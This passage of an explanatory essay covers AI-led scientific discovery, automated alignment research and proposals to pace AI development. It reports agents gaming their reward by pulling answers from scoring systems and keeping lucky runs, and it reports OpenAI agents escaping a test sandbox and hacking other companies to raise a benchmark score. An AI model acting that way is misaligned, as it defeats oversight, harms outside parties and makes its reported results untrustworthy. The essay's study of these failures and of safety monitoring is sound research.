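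The best result was about a gene called CDO1. Its activity before irradiation predicted how strongly a group of other genes would switch on afterwards in 16 breast cancer cell lines, with a correlation of 0.70. Only 0.39% of random genes predicted this as well. Nusrat and Nusrat call the result well supported and note that CDO1 isn't one of the genes radiation researchers usually consider. But people have about 20,000 genes, and 0.39% of them is nearly 80, so a system that searches thousands of genes will find some that look this good by luck. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same data as Kosmos, so the result still needs testing on new cells.

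They rated a third claim as uncertain. Kosmos had picked 12 genes to predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. A score based on these genes put pairs of patients in the right order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was better than 98% of random sets of 12 genes, but 37% of random sets did at least as well when measured by the size of the difference in risk. The genes may simply reflect how fast the tumour cells are dividing, which many other sets of genes would also reflect.

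Kosmos proposed a second gene, OGT, alongside CDO1, but OGT did no better than chance in this test. The usual summary of one success, one uncertain result and one failure omits this result. Four claims are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a reason not to assume that the main conclusions are reliable just because most individual statements in Edison's evaluation were accurate.

### Who makes a discovery

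In June 2025 RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* predicted a long dispute over what counts as a discovery by an AI. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic claimed such a discovery in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, which introduced its new biology laboratory and said that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Researchers first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a gene-editing technology, as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA.

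About 950 agents spent 21 hours looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the search covered 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. The agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One of the most promising came from jumbo phages, large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme was next to a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long.

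Standard search programs sort sequences by features people chose beforehand, so they can miss other unusual features. According to the session transcripts, Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. This is the best evidence that the agents did more than speed up a routine search.

People did more than write the opening prompt, though. Anthropic's announcement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), described its scientists' involvement as limited to the prompt and the laboratory work. But according to the technical report, also quoted there, after the search "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was closer to the report's account when he credited the find "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude.

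Biologists also objected to calling it a discovery at all. Nobody knows what the system does, and Anthropic's team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington, who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery comes from working out what it does. The first step can still matter a great deal, since CRISPR research began when somebody noticed odd repeats, but the importance of those repeats became clear only after years of further work.

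Another team may have seen the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. The team hadn't published, but it had shared its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic denies training Claude on user transcripts and says it knows of no earlier publication describing the system. No public evidence settles whether Claude found the pattern independently. If it did, Mestre's earlier work suggests that the agents can spot things experts consider worth years of study, as does Kosmos's reproduction of unpublished findings. If information leaked, the result is weak evidence of what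 the agents can do.

MIT Technology Review objects more broadly that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools, like microscopes. Some scientists think this misrepresents how knowledge grows, which is usually through collaboration and new tools. In this case, earlier researchers had identified the enzyme and built the databases, and Anthropic's scientists chose what to search for. The magazine still considers it notable that a general-purpose chatbot could narrow down so many candidates.

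Philosophers disagree about whether an AI could deserve the credit even in principle. Some argue that a discoverer must have abilities that AI systems lack, such as awareness of its own reasoning. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject this requirement and argue that discovery depends on successfully crossing a gap in knowledge. Their view would allow an AI to be a discoverer, but it doesn't settle Anthropic's case. The agents may have been the first to describe the pattern publicly, but Harrington cares about what the system does, which is still unknown.

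## Automating alignment research, and the fear of speeding up AI

Five months before announcing its enzyme system, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents did alignment research by themselves. The company calls them automated alignment researchers, or AARs, and hopes they will help people keep control of more powerful systems. The worry is that the same agents can also work on making AI more capable, and may be better at that than at alignment.

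### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers can't test that directly yet, so they use a substitute called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small language model stands in for the human. The small model labels examples, for instance by judging which of two chatbot replies is better, and makes many mistakes. A larger model then trains on those labels. If it learns to copy the labels exactly, it will repeat the mistakes. But it may already be better at recognizing good replies, and the right training method could get it to use that ability.

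The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

The fully supervised student is the same large model trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the fully supervised student 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.23. One that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

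In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and access to a shared forum for findings and a server that scored its results.

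The comparison favors the agents. Assuming eight-hour days, the two researchers worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit results for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. People helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without this help, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human result.

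One of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. The program first has the untrained strong model compare each pair of replies, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how often the weak teacher errs on different kinds of example, and combines the two models' judgments, weighting each by how reliable it seems. The strong model trains on the corrected labels, and the program repeats the correction using the trained model's judgments. Wen and colleagues could follow methods like this, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

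The researchers then tested two methods on new tasks that required judging whether mathematical answers or code were correct. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was poor there. These scores are better evidence than the 0.97, since the agents had not developed the methods on those tasks.

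Anthropic also tried EM Posterior, a method well behind the best one, on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. We can infer little from this about how the best method would do, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's own summary both describe the result as the failure of the winning method.

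The agents also hacked their reward. Some exploited patterns in the data that revealed answers without the teacher's help. Others extracted answers from the scoring system or kept the luckiest of many runs. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. They had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new ones.

### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical job of training small language models out of ten known kinds of bad behaviour. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper about it before seeing any results, and train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks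 and rejected methods that clearly damaged its general abilities.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which punishes uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gets 30%, and one that makes no progress on a benchmark gets zero. An earlier version of the paper, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, lists the best results:

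| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it has reason to know is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
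| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The later version drops "Reliably" from the title and adds "Well-characterized", which fits these figures better. The improvements seem real. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly persisted when an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation.

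The comparison with people is less convincing. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas, and received 30 covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and could test and revise them, while the researchers contributed about four ideas per failure, had at most eight hours, and could not test or revise their ideas. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct one.

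They also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the agent found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. This task is much closer to real alignment work than the small-model experiments. However, the agent was optimising for that audit, which covered only the ten failures, and the team didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive later training on other tasks.

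### Honest agents, wrong conclusions

In both experiments, a computer could calculate the score. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that much of the most important alignment work has no such score. They distinguish crisp tasks, where anyone can verify success and experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. They worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

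Their main example is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that a new AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Because developers can't safely release the system and wait to find out, they have to collect indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, decide how much each result reveals about real behaviour, and combine the results.

Safety studies are hard to combine because they may share assumptions. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a system is safe, then sees ten reassuring results, each three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may be worth little more than one study, which leaves odds of about 3 to 1 and about a 25% chance that the system is dangerous. Treating them as independent would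 then make the assessment disastrously overconfident, even if each study were sound on its own terms.

Agents could therefore produce a convincing but wrong assessment without intending to deceive. Human researchers make such errors too, and in most sciences later work corrects them, but a wrong safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that agents' errors would be harder to catch than humans', and Anthropic's experiments provide some evidence on each.

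The strongest evidence concerns the risk that copies of one model will make the same mistakes because they share their training. In August, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach, as did 95% of those for power seeking. Methods can share an approach without sharing an error, but Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cases of cheating, so a blind spot in that model could affect all three steps. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%, mostly by agents that re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The true rate may be higher, because the monitors may have missed some cases.

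The agents also produced far more methods than people could check by re-running them, so Chen's team relied on short papers and AI monitors. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers under this kind of pressure to miss more errors.

They also argue that when agents are trained to please human judges, the errors that remain are mainly ones the judges don't notice. Anthropic's agents were trying to raise their scores rather than win approval, so the experiments test this claim only indirectly. Still, the April agents kept finding a new trick after each patch, as one would expect from strong pressure on an imperfect measure.

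The evidence is weaker for the claim that agents make mistakes unlike human ones. Wen and colleagues failed to predict the agents' tricks but could recognise them afterwards. There is no evidence yet that agents produce arguments people can't follow at all, although Wen and colleagues expect agents' methods to become hard to verify if developers reward them only for results.

None of this settles the main objection, because the agents in these experiments never had to judge whether a system was safe overall. People chose the measures and decided what the results meant.

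### The case for automating it anyway

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the April study, concedes part of the objection in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He says Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. But he thinks automated alignment research can go ahead without a solution. Several areas already have usable measures, such as PGR and automated audits, and agents with poor judgement about which ideas are promising can try many and keep the ones that work. He also argues that people only need a trustworthy system that is about as good at alignment research as they are. They could still read and understand its work, and it could then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

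In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also proposes working in stages. He separates empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking about it. People have a good record of judging ordinary science, so agents could do a huge amount of empirical work first, including on better ways to supervise agents, which would make it safer to automate the conceptual part. Carlsmith adds that companies will want to solve many of the same evaluation problems because those problems also make it harder to automate other valuable work.

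Both plans will work only if methods that succeed where people can check the answers also succeed where they can't. Anthropic hopes, for example, that better weak-to-strong methods will help train agents to judge fuzzy tasks. But one of the methods from April worked well on mathematics and hurt performance on code, and the researchers could tell only because they had the correct answers, which they wouldn't have on a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues want more research on predicting when training will carry over. Without that, it is hard to see how a developer could rely on such a method for a safety assessment.

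### Why capability may pull ahead

Capability research has less of this problem because a company can train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and test again. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that revenue eventually gives companies an objective measure of capability, and that they can recover from failed capability research and try again.

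Little in Anthropic's August setup is specific to safety. Someone could replace the safety benchmarks with programming tests and use the same agents to make models more capable, much as Sakana's Agentic Scientist improved a model's mathematics. If AI-written research improves with the underlying models, as Sakana claims, each improvement could help produce the next, a loop called recursive self-improvement. In Carlsmith's worst scenarios, this loop speeds up while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers.

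Chen and colleagues share part of this concern. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took about half an hour of training. More serious failures may appear only when a system works by itself for days, so each test would take much longer. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, even with many agents working on it.

The builders have their own reasons for wanting speed. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that automated research would make advanced AI cheaper for people everywhere, and that an automated researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. Dario Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about what AI could do, delay does real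 harm. But how much automated research improves safety depends on how much of the agents' time companies give to safety work, and OpenAI admits it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by 2028, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target, and it aims to meet the second by March 2028. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

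By that definition OpenAI has its intern, but it needs a good deal of supervision. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents in OpenAI's research organisation now do 3.1 working days' work for each human working day. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than such numbers suggest, because research has other bottlenecks, including computing power.

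### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after this case of reward hacking.

A week after that disclosure, on 28 July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. They argued that competition discourages any company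 or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company.

Restricting one model may do little to slow a company's research as a whole. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of possible hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's own data, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the difference.

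Amodei called for slower capability gains in September and proposed legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. It also proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

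The waiting period is the proposal aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement. If an agent takes about 60 hours to fix ten known failures, as in the August study, a company could make 24 to 36 consecutive attempts during the wait. That would be a lot of time for problems that people already know how to measure, but it might be too little to discover new failures that appear only in long projects, or to decide whether the evidence shows that a model is safe.

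Critics also point to Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. Some researchers doubt the warning itself. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accuses the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to have someone else write and enforce it, but it doesn't show that the risk is imaginary.

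Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a different reason to doubt a sudden takeoff. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to affect society only as fast as people and institutions can change, even though they accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. This gap could slow capability research wherever it needs good judgement, though by Bowkis's argument it would slow alignment research more.

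Their view is more reassuring about the wider economy than about AI companies, which can adopt new tools much faster than a hospital or a ministry. In January 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day.
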